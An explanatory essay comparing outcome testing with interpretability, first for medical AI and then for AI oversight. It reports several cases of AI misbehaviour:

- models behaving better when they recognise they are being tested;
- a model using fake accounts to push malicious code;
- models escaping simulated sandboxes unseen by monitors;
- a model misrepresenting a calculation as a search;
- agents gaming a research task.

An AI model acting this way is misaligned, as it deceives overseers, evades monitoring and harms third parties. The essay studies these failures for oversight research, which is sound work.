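That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The drugs reduced the extra beats as doctors expected, and the researchers had confirmed this in each patient. The mistake was to assume that fewer extra beats would mean fewer deaths. Similarly, someone can correctly identify one step of a neural network's computation and still be wrong about what the whole system will do.

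Researchers discovered the danger of the asthma rule by reading a model, which seems to count against London's argument. But they had tested only the pneumonia models' predictions, not what would happen if hospitals acted on them. A randomised trial of the models in use would probably have revealed the fault too, but only through the deaths of some asthmatic patients. So London's argument is strong when the evidence is a trial of the system in use, but much weaker when the evidence is a high score on past cases.

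### Why a model is harder to approve than a drug

Critics of the comparison with drugs point out that a drug is the same substance in every hospital. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* quotes a reply to London arguing that people often expect drug trial results to hold outside the trial, whereas a model can do much worse at another hospital in the same city because the data there are different. *Stop comparing spells*, a defence of mechanistic reasoning in medicine, adds that black boxes fail without anyone noticing until patients come to harm.

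*Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* suggests that an X-ray machine is a better comparison than a tablet. Anyone can swallow a tablet, but only specialists may operate an X-ray machine, because someone has to understand enough about how it works to control the ways it can fail. This is a fair point about training, though an operator can learn when a machine fails without learning much physics. A list of the circumstances in which a model has failed might help a radiologist more than a heat map.

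Another reply is that a model's accuracy helps patients only if doctors use it. Babic and colleagues note that the effectiveness of medical AI depends largely on its users, who may defer to an algorithm too readily or refuse to use it at all. If doctors distrust and ignore a system because they can't see how it works, a less accurate one that they understand could save more lives. Joshua Hatherley's thesis on doctors and patients, *Data over dialogue* (2023), similarly concludes that reducing the risks of medical AI depends on how people relate to these systems as well as on how accurate they are.

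Explanations could help users, but that makes them a design feature whose effect has to be measured in trials, and the trials that did so found mostly small benefits. Babic and colleagues propose another feature, letting users change the inputs and see how the output responds. They cite evidence that people who can interact with an algorithm accept its predictions more readily. That solves the problem of unused models, but it doesn't mean that users trust a model only as much as its accuracy warrants. Babic and colleagues make an exception for decisions about fairness, such as who gets one of a limited number of dialysis machines, where they recommend an inherently interpretable model even if it is less accurate.

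### A sepsis model that spread before outsiders tested it

Outcome testing protects patients only if someone does it. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a large US supplier of electronic health records, sold the model and had reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83. In a 2021 external validation in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63.

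At the alert threshold the hospital used, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts in 18% of all hospital stays. About one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis or later developed it. The model caught 7% of the sepsis patients whose doctors had been slow to give antibiotics, who would have benefited most from an alert.

In 2022 Epic released a revised version and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. Michigan researchers examined the original model more closely in a 2024 *NEJM AI* paper. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when it used data from their whole stay, but 53% of the time, barely better than guessing, when it used only data from before doctors had ordered a blood culture. It seems to have learned largely from signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, similar to the "lactate test ordered"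 input in the toy example.

This history supports both sides. Checking the model against outcomes revealed that it was poor without anyone examining its internals. But by then the model had been in use for years, and finding out why it had looked so good required investigating what information it depended on.

### What regulators ask developers to explain

Under US law, explanation can help software avoid regulation. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that advises doctors from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify. The Food and Drug Administration assesses whether AI that counts as a device is safe and effective, but does not generally require an explanation of each output. It does not usually require a trial either. Babic and colleagues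 noted in 2021 that most AI devices had reached the market after their makers showed that they were substantially equivalent to an existing product. In 2024 the US, Canadian and UK regulators jointly published non-binding principles that encourage developers to describe a model's logic where they can.

England's National Health Service has two safety standards for health software, which require a log of hazards and a documented argument that the remaining risks are acceptable. Gigiu (2025), in *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*, points out that neither standard defines what evidence of interpretability an AI should provide. He proposes using heat maps, SHAP values and similar outputs. These would be weak evidence that a model reasons correctly, because they easily miss faults. His suggestion to track them over time is more promising, because a sudden shift in what a model appears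 to rely on could be a useful warning even if no single explanation were quite right.

The European Union goes furthest. Article 13 of its AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires that human overseers be able to stay alert to automation bias. These duties were originally due to start for medical devices in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to a year. The Act does not specify whether "interpret" means explaining individual outputs or only knowing a system's accuracy and limits.

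### What outcome testing needs

A regulator can afford to be relaxed about explanations when outcomes are easy to observe. Learning from outcomes needs:

- a right answer that somebody can establish independently, and soon enough to act on
- many similar cases
- errors that people can survive and correct
- test conditions that resemble those of real use

The arrhythmia trial had all of these. Deaths are easy to count, there were 1,498 patients, and the researchers had an answer in about two years. About 37 more patients died on the drugs than on the placebo, which was terrible, but doctors could still stop prescribing the drugs.

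Outcomes come fairly close to replacing explanations for an AI that repairs software bugs. Its repairs either pass the tests or don't, there are thousands of them, and a programmer can undo most bad ones. If a smarter-than-human system drew up a country's plan for controlling later AI systems, it could take years to learn whether the plan was good, the plan could not be tried elsewhere first, and a serious mistake might leave nobody able to correct it. Most of the work people hope to give such systems lies somewhere between these examples. The sceptic's pessimism about explanations therefore matters more for tasks whose outcomes are harder to test and mistakes harder to undo.

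### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails in a share $p$ of cases, and each trial is independent of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one at which such a record would occur only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05$$

Taking logarithms, and using the fact that $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small, gives

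$$p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

This is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained to doctors in a 1983 article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* After 3,000 trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. A drug that harms 1 patient in 5,000 could easily pass a trial of that size, which is one reason drug monitoring continues after approval.

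For an AI with a million uses a day, the bounds look less comforting.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures a day this would allow |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

Ten failures a day would be excellent for a spelling checker, but if a single failure could be catastrophic, even the result in the last row is far from good enough.

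The rule also requires independent trials. If a tester writes 100 scenarios and makes 30 small variations of each, the system may succeed or fail on all 30 variations of a scenario together. In the worst case there are only 100 real trials, and the bound rises from 0.1% to 3%. The trials must also be a fair sample of the situations the system will meet. Testing on chest X-rays from one hospital cannot establish a failure rate for another, however many X-rays are used. A system using a shortcut that works everywhere, like those DeGrave and colleagues described, would pass the test at both.

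### Systems that recognise the test

A lithium tablet works the same way whether or not the patient is in a trial, but a language model may behave differently in a test because the text it receives can reveal that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

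To see what this could do to the rule of three, suppose that a system recognises a share $a$ of its trials as tests and never misbehaves in those, and that it never suspects a test in real use. Only the remaining trials carry any information, so the bound becomes

$$p\lesssim\frac{3}{n(1-a)}$$

With 3,000 clean trials and $a=0.96$, only 120 trials count as evidence, so the failure rate in use could be as high as 1 in 40. If the system recognised every test, the record would put no limit on that rate, and more trials of the same kind would not help.

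That is a worst case. The bound fails only to the extent that the model behaves better in tests than in real use, so AISI's 96% should not go directly into the formula. A model can wonder whether it is being tested without believing that it is, and even that belief may not change its behavior. It might also wonder just as often in real use, which would make the tests representative.

Researchers have only begun to study whether models do this, and the results so far are mixed. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in safety tests than in comparable situations in real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, with performance moving in opposite directions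 depending on whether the stated purpose was true or false.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a more worrying pattern from an informal experiment on Claude Fable 5.2. The model took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs of a task built to tempt it, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and covered one artificial task, and peralice calls the results tentative. They also fit the OpenAI study better than they first seem to, because the added line mentioned what the benchmark measured. If the pattern is general, a developer who looked only at runs labelled as a benchmark would underestimate the model's cheating by a factor of about five.

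Anthropic has looked for test awareness inside its models. Investigators used interpretability tools to review records of Mythos 5.2's behaviour in automated audits, and an AI judge scored whether an internal sense of being tested had shaped a real choice. The judge found that it had in 43% of the records, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) objects that the company hardly estimated how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The objection is fair, but the exercise still bears on whether outcomes can replace explanations. A drug company can check whether its trial was valid without looking inside the pill, but Anthropic needed something like an explanation just to know how far it could rely on its behavioural tests.

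The trend extends beyond one company. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the level of US models within months.

### Mistaking real people for a test

During an AISI test of hacking skills in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. It used fake accounts to press a developer to approve malicious code (XenoSpectrum, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*, 2026).

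Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran simulated versions of the incident. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm real people. So an innocent misunderstanding does not fully explain the behaviour. The researchers recommend that testers count bad behaviour as evidence of misalignment even if the model reasons that the situation is a simulation.

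Newer models behaved better in these experiments. According to XenoSpectrum, AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this is because of better training or greater awareness of being tested. The improved scores fit both explanations equally well, so someone who sees only test behaviour cannot tell which is right, even though the two imply very different things about how the models will act in use.

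### Making tests look like real use

One remedy is to build tests from real use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes recent conversations with an older model, removes its last reply and has a new model write one instead. GPT-5.2 judged 5.1% of these replayed conversations to be tests, compared with 5.4% of genuine conversations. For traditional tests made mostly of artificial examples, the figure was almost 100%.

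OpenAI could also check its forecasts once the new models were in use. It studied about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of bad behaviour, and for one model, GPT-5.4, it recorded its predictions in advance. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, though a few errors were about ten times larger. The method would also have uncovered a fault nobody had been looking for: a model used a web browser as a calculator and presented this as a search. This result compares well with the heat maps that failed to reveal unknown faults, and it required no explanation of the model's internals.

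AI agents are harder to test this way because they act on files and websites that keep changing. OpenAI had another model simulate the agent's tools. At first, a model trained to distinguish real runs from simulated ones nearly always succeeded. Once the simulating model had access to copies of the original files and past tool responses, the simulated runs became almost indistinguishable from real ones.

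Replaying conversations largely solves the problem of unrealistic tests, at least for current models, but it helps less with the other conditions. OpenAI states that the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, which is another instance of the rule of three. Past conversations also cannot include opportunities that arise only once a system is more capable or has more power than its predecessors. A person or another model must still recognise a bad reply. OpenAI adds that it relies on reading the model's chain of thought to detect some kinds of misbehaviour, so the method would miss these if future models reasoned less openly.

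Monitoring after release has a similar weakness, because misbehavior may become harder to detect as AI systems become more capable, whereas a drug's side effects do not become harder to detect as the drug gets stronger. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. In one experiment, researchers had models try to escape from a simulated sandbox, a restricted environment meant to contain them, while a monitor watched only their actions. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that in the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, and the tested version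 had its safeguards switched off. The monitor still caught nearly all of the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

### Answers that are easier to check than to find

Some answers are hard to find but easy to verify. Finding the two primes that multiply to 8,633 takes a while by hand, but anyone told they are 89 and 97 can check in seconds. For tasks like this, overseers can rely on a system far more capable than themselves without understanding it or trusting its motives.

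In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem in mathematics about how well computers can approximate the best solution to hard puzzles. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) how the proof came with a version for Lean, a program that checks every step against a small set of logical rules. A false step would fail the check even if it persuaded a human reader. This is as close as anyone has come to replacing explanation completely, since the proof is correct whatever the AI was aiming at.

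People still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they think it means. Experts can do that for a famous conjecture by reading a few definitions, but it is much harder for software. A proof that a program sorts a list correctly does not rule out that the program also sends the list to a stranger, unless somebody thought to forbid that in the specification. And nobody knows how to write a specification for good medical advice or a wise policy. Machine checking works best where people can say precisely what they want, so it helps less with worries about a system's aims, which are mostly about things people failed to specify.

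### Using AI to check AI

When no formal check exists, overseers might get help from other AI systems. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes having two systems argue for opposing answers in front of a less capable judge. The hope is that lying is harder than exposing a lie, because an opponent needs only to find one false step and point it out to the judge.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Judges answered questions about stories they had not read, while the debaters could see the text and quote from it. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had no help. But the judges lacked only information. They could have understood the stories, and the system confirmed that quotations were genuine. An overseer who could not follow the subject even with all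 the evidence would be worse off. The radiologists who accepted correct answers on the strength of faulty reasoning show how easily a detailed argument can persuade an expert.

*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimated how often oversight would succeed as the gap in ability grows. It treated oversight as a contest between an overseer and a stronger system, and rated both on the Elo scale used in chess. At a gap of 400 points, where the stronger chess player would be expected to score about 91%, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate but only 10.0% of the time when the overseer had to find a deliberately hidden flaw in computer code. These estimates come from particular games, but they suggest that debate works better than some alternatives and is still far too unreliable for overseeing a dangerous system.

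In theory, a dishonest debater can also make an argument so long that it must contain an error, but neither side can find it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) presents a form of debate meant to prevent this. The paper proves that an honest debater can win without vastly more computing power than its opponent, provided that the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in judging its parts do not change the conclusion. It is unclear how many real questions have stable arguments.

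A further idea is to train a strong model on a weaker supervisor's judgements and hope that it learns what the supervisor was trying to teach, without copying the mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using small models in place of human supervisors. They measured success by the share of the gap that the strong model recovered:

$$\text{gap recovered}=\frac{\text{strong model with weak supervision}-\text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong model with correct answers}-\text{weak supervisor}}$$

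A strong model trained by a supervisor that is right 60% of the time might reach 75% accuracy. If the same model would reach 90% when trained on correct answers, it has recovered half the gap between 60% and 90%. On language tasks, GPT-4 performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 when supervised by a model at the level of the much older GPT-2. It did much worse at learning which chatbot replies people prefer, a task closer to what alignment requires.

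In 2026 Anthropic had AI agents work on the method itself, as described in *Automated Alignment Researchers*. Two human researchers had spent a week on the problem and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 reached 97% after another five days. Their best technique recovered 94% on new mathematics problems and 47% on new coding problems. However, it brought no significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, with the company's regular training system.

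The agents also looked for ways around the task. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it had the strong model choose that answer and ignored the weak supervisor. The researchers could spot this and measure progress because they had the correct answers, which they also needed to calculate the denominator of the fraction. They could not calculate how much of the gap remained for a system whose work nobody can check.

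## Do methods that trace a model's internal computation avoid the failures of heat maps?

Overseers have more reason to examine how a system reaches its answers when nobody can check the answers themselves. Some people accept that explanations of medical AI disappointed doctors but expect better results in alignment, because alignment researchers use different tools. A heat map summarises how an output depends on an input, whereas the newer methods measure and change the steps in between. Even some critics of medical explanations see promise in this. Afroogh and colleagues, who include Marzyeh Ghassemi, want researchers to stop explaining black boxes to users but keep analysing models' internals. Researchers have since tested the newer methods with checks like those that heat maps failed, and the results are mixed.

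### How heat maps failed

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether a heat map depends on what the network has learned. They made a map for a trained network, then replaced its weights with random numbers one layer at a time, starting nearest the output, and made a new map at each step. Replacing all the weights erases what the network learned, so if the final map looks the same as the original, the original cannot have reflected that learning.

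They also shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

Guided backpropagation and a variant called guided Grad-CAM failed the tests, because their maps hardly changed however much of the network the researchers randomised. Plain gradients, which measure the output's sensitivity to each pixel, passed. So did Grad-CAM, which does a similar calculation on the network's last image-processing layer.

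With other methods, the maps still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers had randomised several layers, but their positive and negative values no longer had any relation to the original ones. The outline remained because these methods multiply the gradient by the image itself. The maps that failed also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects and needs no training. A map of an X-ray could likewise look convincing just because it neatly traces the heart and ribs.

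*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's result depends on the images used. When each picture contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted that object and gave visibly different maps for a random network. Even a method that passes the test may be inaccurate, because its maps can change with the weights and still misrepresent what they do.

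Heat-map methods can also rank the same inputs differently. Suppose a network's output is $3x_1+x_2$, with $x_1=0.1$ and $x_2=0.9$. The gradient method gives the inputs scores of 3 and 1, because the output is three times as sensitive to $x_1$. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives 0.3 and 0.9, because $x_2$ contributed more to this particular output. Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things, and a doctor who sees only a coloured picture can't tell which one it shows. The 34 people whom Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed reported using 16 feature-attribution techniques, and 44.1% had trouble knowing how to check an explanation's quality.

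Tiny changes to an image can alter a heat map because the gradient can change abruptly. If a network outputs the larger of two inputs, and these are 0.51 and 0.50, the gradient attributes the output entirely to the first. If the two values are swapped, it attributes the output entirely to the second, although each input has changed by only 0.01 and the output is still 0.51. Adebayo and colleagues cite two teams that deliberately manipulated heat maps.

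### Reading a direction and pushing on it

The newer methods work with activations, the lists of numbers that a network's layers produce as it processes an input. At each layer, a language model produces a list of perhaps several thousand numbers for every word or part of a word. A concept often corresponds to a particular pattern of higher and lower numbers in this list, called a direction, as "ruler" did in the skin-cancer network.

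A linear probe is the simplest way to find such a direction. Researchers collect activations for examples with and without some property, then fit a weight for each number in the list. For a new activation $a$, the probe calculates

$$s=w^\top a+b$$

where $w$ is the list of fitted weights and $b$ is a constant. A high score $s$ means that the property is probably present.

Probes can work very well. In a research update from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to detect when a user wanted help with something harmful. They used about 4,000 prompts, some of them disguised with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its safety training. The probe had an AUC of about 0.999 on 3,850 prompts from other sources, which included unfamiliar jailbreaks and harmless requests that looked harmful.

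A successful probe shows that the information is present, not that the model uses it. Networks trained for other purposes contained information about patients' race, for example, without necessarily relying on it. Activation steering provides the missing experiment. While the model is running, researchers push its activation $h$ in the direction $v$ that they think represents the concept:

$$h'=h+\alpha\lVert h\rVert\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

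The double bars mean the length of a list of numbers, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. If $v$ represents what the researchers think it does, the model's behaviour should change in the way they predicted. They also need to try a random direction at the same strength, because a strong enough push in any direction will change the model's behaviour.

The COVID-19 researchers did much the same when they swapped text markers between X-rays and compared the effect with that of swapping random patches. So testing a cause by changing it is not unique to the newer methods. But steering can change an intermediate step in the model's computation without changing the input, which an image swap cannot do.

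Steering has not been very impressive as a way of controlling models. Orgad and colleagues cite a benchmark, AxBench, in which prompting and further training often worked better. This weakness matters less to an overseer who wants to test a claim about the model, because an instruction that makes a model behave honestly doesn't show which part of its activity represents honesty.

### Splitting activity into features

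A probe finds only concepts that researchers already know to look for. With a sparse autoencoder, they can search for concepts without labelled examples. This method relies on the superposition hypothesis, the idea that a network layer stores more concepts than it has numbers by giving each concept its own direction and using only a few at a time.

The autoencoder is a small additional network that rewrites an activation $x$ as a weighted sum of directions from a large dictionary. In the standard form given by Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, slightly simplified, the approximation is

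$$\hat{x}=\sum_j z_j d_j$$

where $d_j$ is a direction, usually called a feature, and $z_j\ge 0$ is the amount of it in this activation. Training adjusts the directions, and the rule for choosing the amounts, to minimise the average of

$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j z_j$$

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalises large totals, which encourages the autoencoder to use few features, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two.

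For example, suppose that a layer has only two numbers and the dictionary has three directions, "hospital" at (1, 0), "French" at (0, 1) and "anger" at (0.6, 0.8). The activation is (1.2, 1.6). Two units of "anger" reproduce it exactly, but so do 1.2 units of "hospital" plus 1.6 of "French". With $\lambda=0.1$, the loss is 0.2 for "anger" alone and 0.28 for the pair, so minimizing the loss selects "anger". If the text was a French hospital leaflet, that is wrong, and we could not tell from the loss.

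Real dictionaries are much larger. Korznikov and colleagues used 73,728 directions for one layer of a small Google model, Gemma 2 2B, whose activations have 2,304 numbers. The directions come without names. To label one, the researchers gave a language model up to 15 passages that activated it most and asked for a short description. A second language model then used the description to predict which of 100 other passages activated the direction. Its accuracy is the direction's interpretability score, and random guessing would score 50%.

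The label is therefore itself a post-hoc explanation. The model that writes it has information about when the feature is active, but not about what the network does with it. Researchers can test a label by changing the feature and watching the output, but nobody does this by hand for tens of thousands of features.

### Following features through the network

A list of features doesn't show how they combine to produce an answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes a method intended to reconstruct the steps that lead to the answer.

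1. **Build a substitute.** The researchers train a relative of the sparse autoencoder to imitate one type of component in the network, the blocks that process each word position separately. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest version had 30 million features.
2. **Correct it for one prompt.** They add back whatever the substitute got wrong on that prompt. They also hold fixed the model's attention, which determines the earlier words it draws on. The substitute's output now matches the original exactly.
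3. **Calculate the connections.** The influence of one feature on another is the activity of the first multiplied by the strength of the connection. The influences on a feature add up to its total input.
4. **Remove the clutter.** Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. Deleting the least influential features typically leaves a tenth of the graph and about 80% of the behaviour it explained.
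5. **Test the result.** The researchers change a feature in the original model and check whether later features and the output respond as the graph predicts.

In one example, an 18-layer model was given the name of an invented organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group, and the first letter of its acronym, N. It completed the acronym with "DAG". In the graph, the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activated features for saying their first letter, which in turn activated features for saying "DAG".

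A heat map could have highlighted the same three words, but the graph also contains hypotheses about how those words affect the answer, for instance that the features for "Digital" act partly through features for saying D. Researchers can test these hypotheses by suppressing features along the way. Ameisen and colleagues report that such experiments generally agreed with their graphs, with some deviations. The open-source program *circuit-tracer* lets other researchers set features to chosen values and see how the output changes.

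The word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that it mainly affects attention, which the method holds fixed and therefore doesn't explain. The graph shows what information moved from one word to another, but not why the model moved it.

### Putting activations into words

The newest methods use language models to describe activations in ordinary sentences. One such model, an activation oracle, answers questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained oracles on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about the instructions a model had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and guesses at the words just before or after the recorded activations. They put each activation into the oracle's prompt using the steering formula above with $\alpha=1$, which pushes the oracle's own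 activations in the direction recorded from the other model.

The oracles could then answer questions very different from those in their training, including questions about facts that the other model had learned in further training and that weren't in the text. But an oracle can also guess from the question itself. If someone asks whether the other model has inferred that the user is Russian, "yes" may be a plausible answer whatever the activation contains.

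A natural language autoencoder avoids this by asking no question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model together. One, the verbaliser, receives an activation $h$ and writes a description $z$. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the average error:

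$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert h-\text{reconstruction}(z)\rVert^2$$

A description that omits important information should make the activation harder to rebuild. But the loss doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. Without an initial stage of training on ordinary text summaries, some early versions produced garbled text even as their reconstructions improved.

To test one description of Claude Opus 4.6's activity, the researchers gave the model a line of a rhyme about someone who saw a carrot and had to grab it. Before the model began the next line, the description suggested that it planned to end that line with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrot" with "cheese". They had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations and steered the model along the difference between them. When the steering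 was strong enough, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings, although the steering succeeded only about half the time.

A second experiment is harder to explain as just steering the model towards certain words. The user asked for an odd number, but the model's instructions said it would be rewarded for even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered the model with the difference. It then gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than when they steered it in a random direction. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so it seems to have changed something the model used to choose its answer.

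The method has also helped developers find faulty training data. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model persistently treated the user as a native Russian speaker, even before the text gave any plausible reason to do so. This led the researchers to look for, and find, training examples in which the question had been translated into English but the answer was still in the original language.

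### Features from networks that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) gave sparse autoencoders a version of the test that guided backpropagation had failed. They replaced the weights of language models, which ranged from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with random numbers. They trained autoencoders on both the original and the random networks and had a language model label the features.

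In many settings, especially with larger models, the labels scored about as well for random networks as for trained ones, so a good average score doesn't show that an autoencoder has found something the network learned. Scores did fall almost to chance when the researchers kept the trained network but gave every word a new random code each time it appeared.

A likely reason is that even a random network passes information about its input from layer to layer. A feature can therefore respond only to the word "Tuesday", which makes it easy to label, without the network having learned anything. Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks tended to respond to one or a few words at every depth. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as we would expect if they represented more abstract concepts.

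The features changed when the network became random, but their interpretability scores often did not. This is less damaging than the failure of guided backpropagation, where the explanations themselves stayed the same. The autoencoder arguably gave an accurate description of a network that does very little. But a researcher who looks only at the scores would be misled, much as a doctor would be by a heat map that neatly outlines a heart.

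### Random features that pass causal tests

Korznikov and colleagues left the language model intact but restricted the autoencoder. In one version, they set the dictionary's directions at random and kept them fixed during training. In another, they let training change the directions but kept them close to their random starting points.

The second version did almost as well as a fully trained autoencoder. Its features scored 0.88 on average for interpretability, compared with 0.90, and in one design it reconstructed 79% of the variation in the activations, compared with 85%. It also did well in a causal test, in which researchers replace some of the features active for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French. The second version reached 0.78 on this test, while the fully trained autoencoder scored 0.72 to 0.74 at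 most settings.

Causal testing can still leave researchers with a misleading explanation, because the test allows them to train a selector that picks which features to swap. With more than 70,000 directions to choose from, the selector can probably find some combination that carries the information about countries, whether or not the network uses those directions as units. A successful edit shows that the researchers moved the right information, but not that they identified the network's own concepts.

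However, keeping the directions "close to random" leaves more room for learning than it seems to. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Since $0.8^2+0.6^2=1$, such a direction can also have a similarity of 0.6 with a new direction unrelated to its starting point. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about $1/\sqrt{2304}$, or 0.02. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, reconstruction fell to 58% and the causal score to between 0.57 and 0.62. Training therefore has an effect that these tests can detect, though a smaller one than the high scores suggest. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not as a final judgment of the method.

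Their other experiment is more worrying for alignment. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time, so that they could check an autoencoder's features against the true directions. Some directions were common and others very rare, as in real models. The four autoencoder designs they tested each reconstructed about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions. The best, TopK, recovered 43%.

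The autoencoders found the common directions and missed the rare ones. The loss encourages this, because the rarest directions could be about 20,000 times less frequent than the most common, so leaving one out adds little to the average error. If a model had a rarely used feature for deceiving its overseers, finding it would do little to reduce the loss. The experiment was artificial, and its directions occurred independently of one another, unlike real concepts. The choice of design also matters a great deal, since TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions when all were equally common.

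### Google DeepMind's disappointing results

A flawed method can still be useful, so Smith and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders could beat simpler methods at a practical task. They expected a detector of harmful requests to work better on unfamiliar prompts if it used only a few meaningful features. They thought an ordinary probe, which uses every number in the activation, was more likely to pick up irrelevant patterns.

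Detectors that used a single feature did worse than the ordinary probe, even after the autoencoders had been trained further on chat conversations. Detectors with five or more features were close to perfect on familiar kinds of prompt but did less well on new ones. The reconstructed activations also lacked some relevant information. A probe trained on them had an AUC 0.04 to 0.05 lower on unfamiliar prompts than one trained on the originals.

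The team decided to give sparse autoencoders a lower priority because attempts to use them for other tasks had also failed, and most of the successes involved rather contrived problems. They argued that if the method were a big step forward, researchers should not have found it so hard to show that it was useful.

Sparse autoencoders did help the team find a shortcut in its own data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless examples contained questions. This is the same kind of mistake as training a COVID-19 detector on images whose text markers differ between positive and negative cases. The researchers corrected it before comparing the methods, so the comparison may understate what the autoencoders contributed. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler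 methods could detect such patterns about as well.

Samuel Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected to the DeepMind team's interpretation of its results, arguing that even an autoencoder that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not produce better detectors, and that the experiment therefore did not test whether the autoencoder had found the right concepts. He also thinks interpretability is most valuable when no dataset isolates what an overseer cares about. For example, a model might tell people what it believes or what they already believe. As long as people are right, both habits produce the same answers, so those answers can't be used to train a probe to tell the habits apart.

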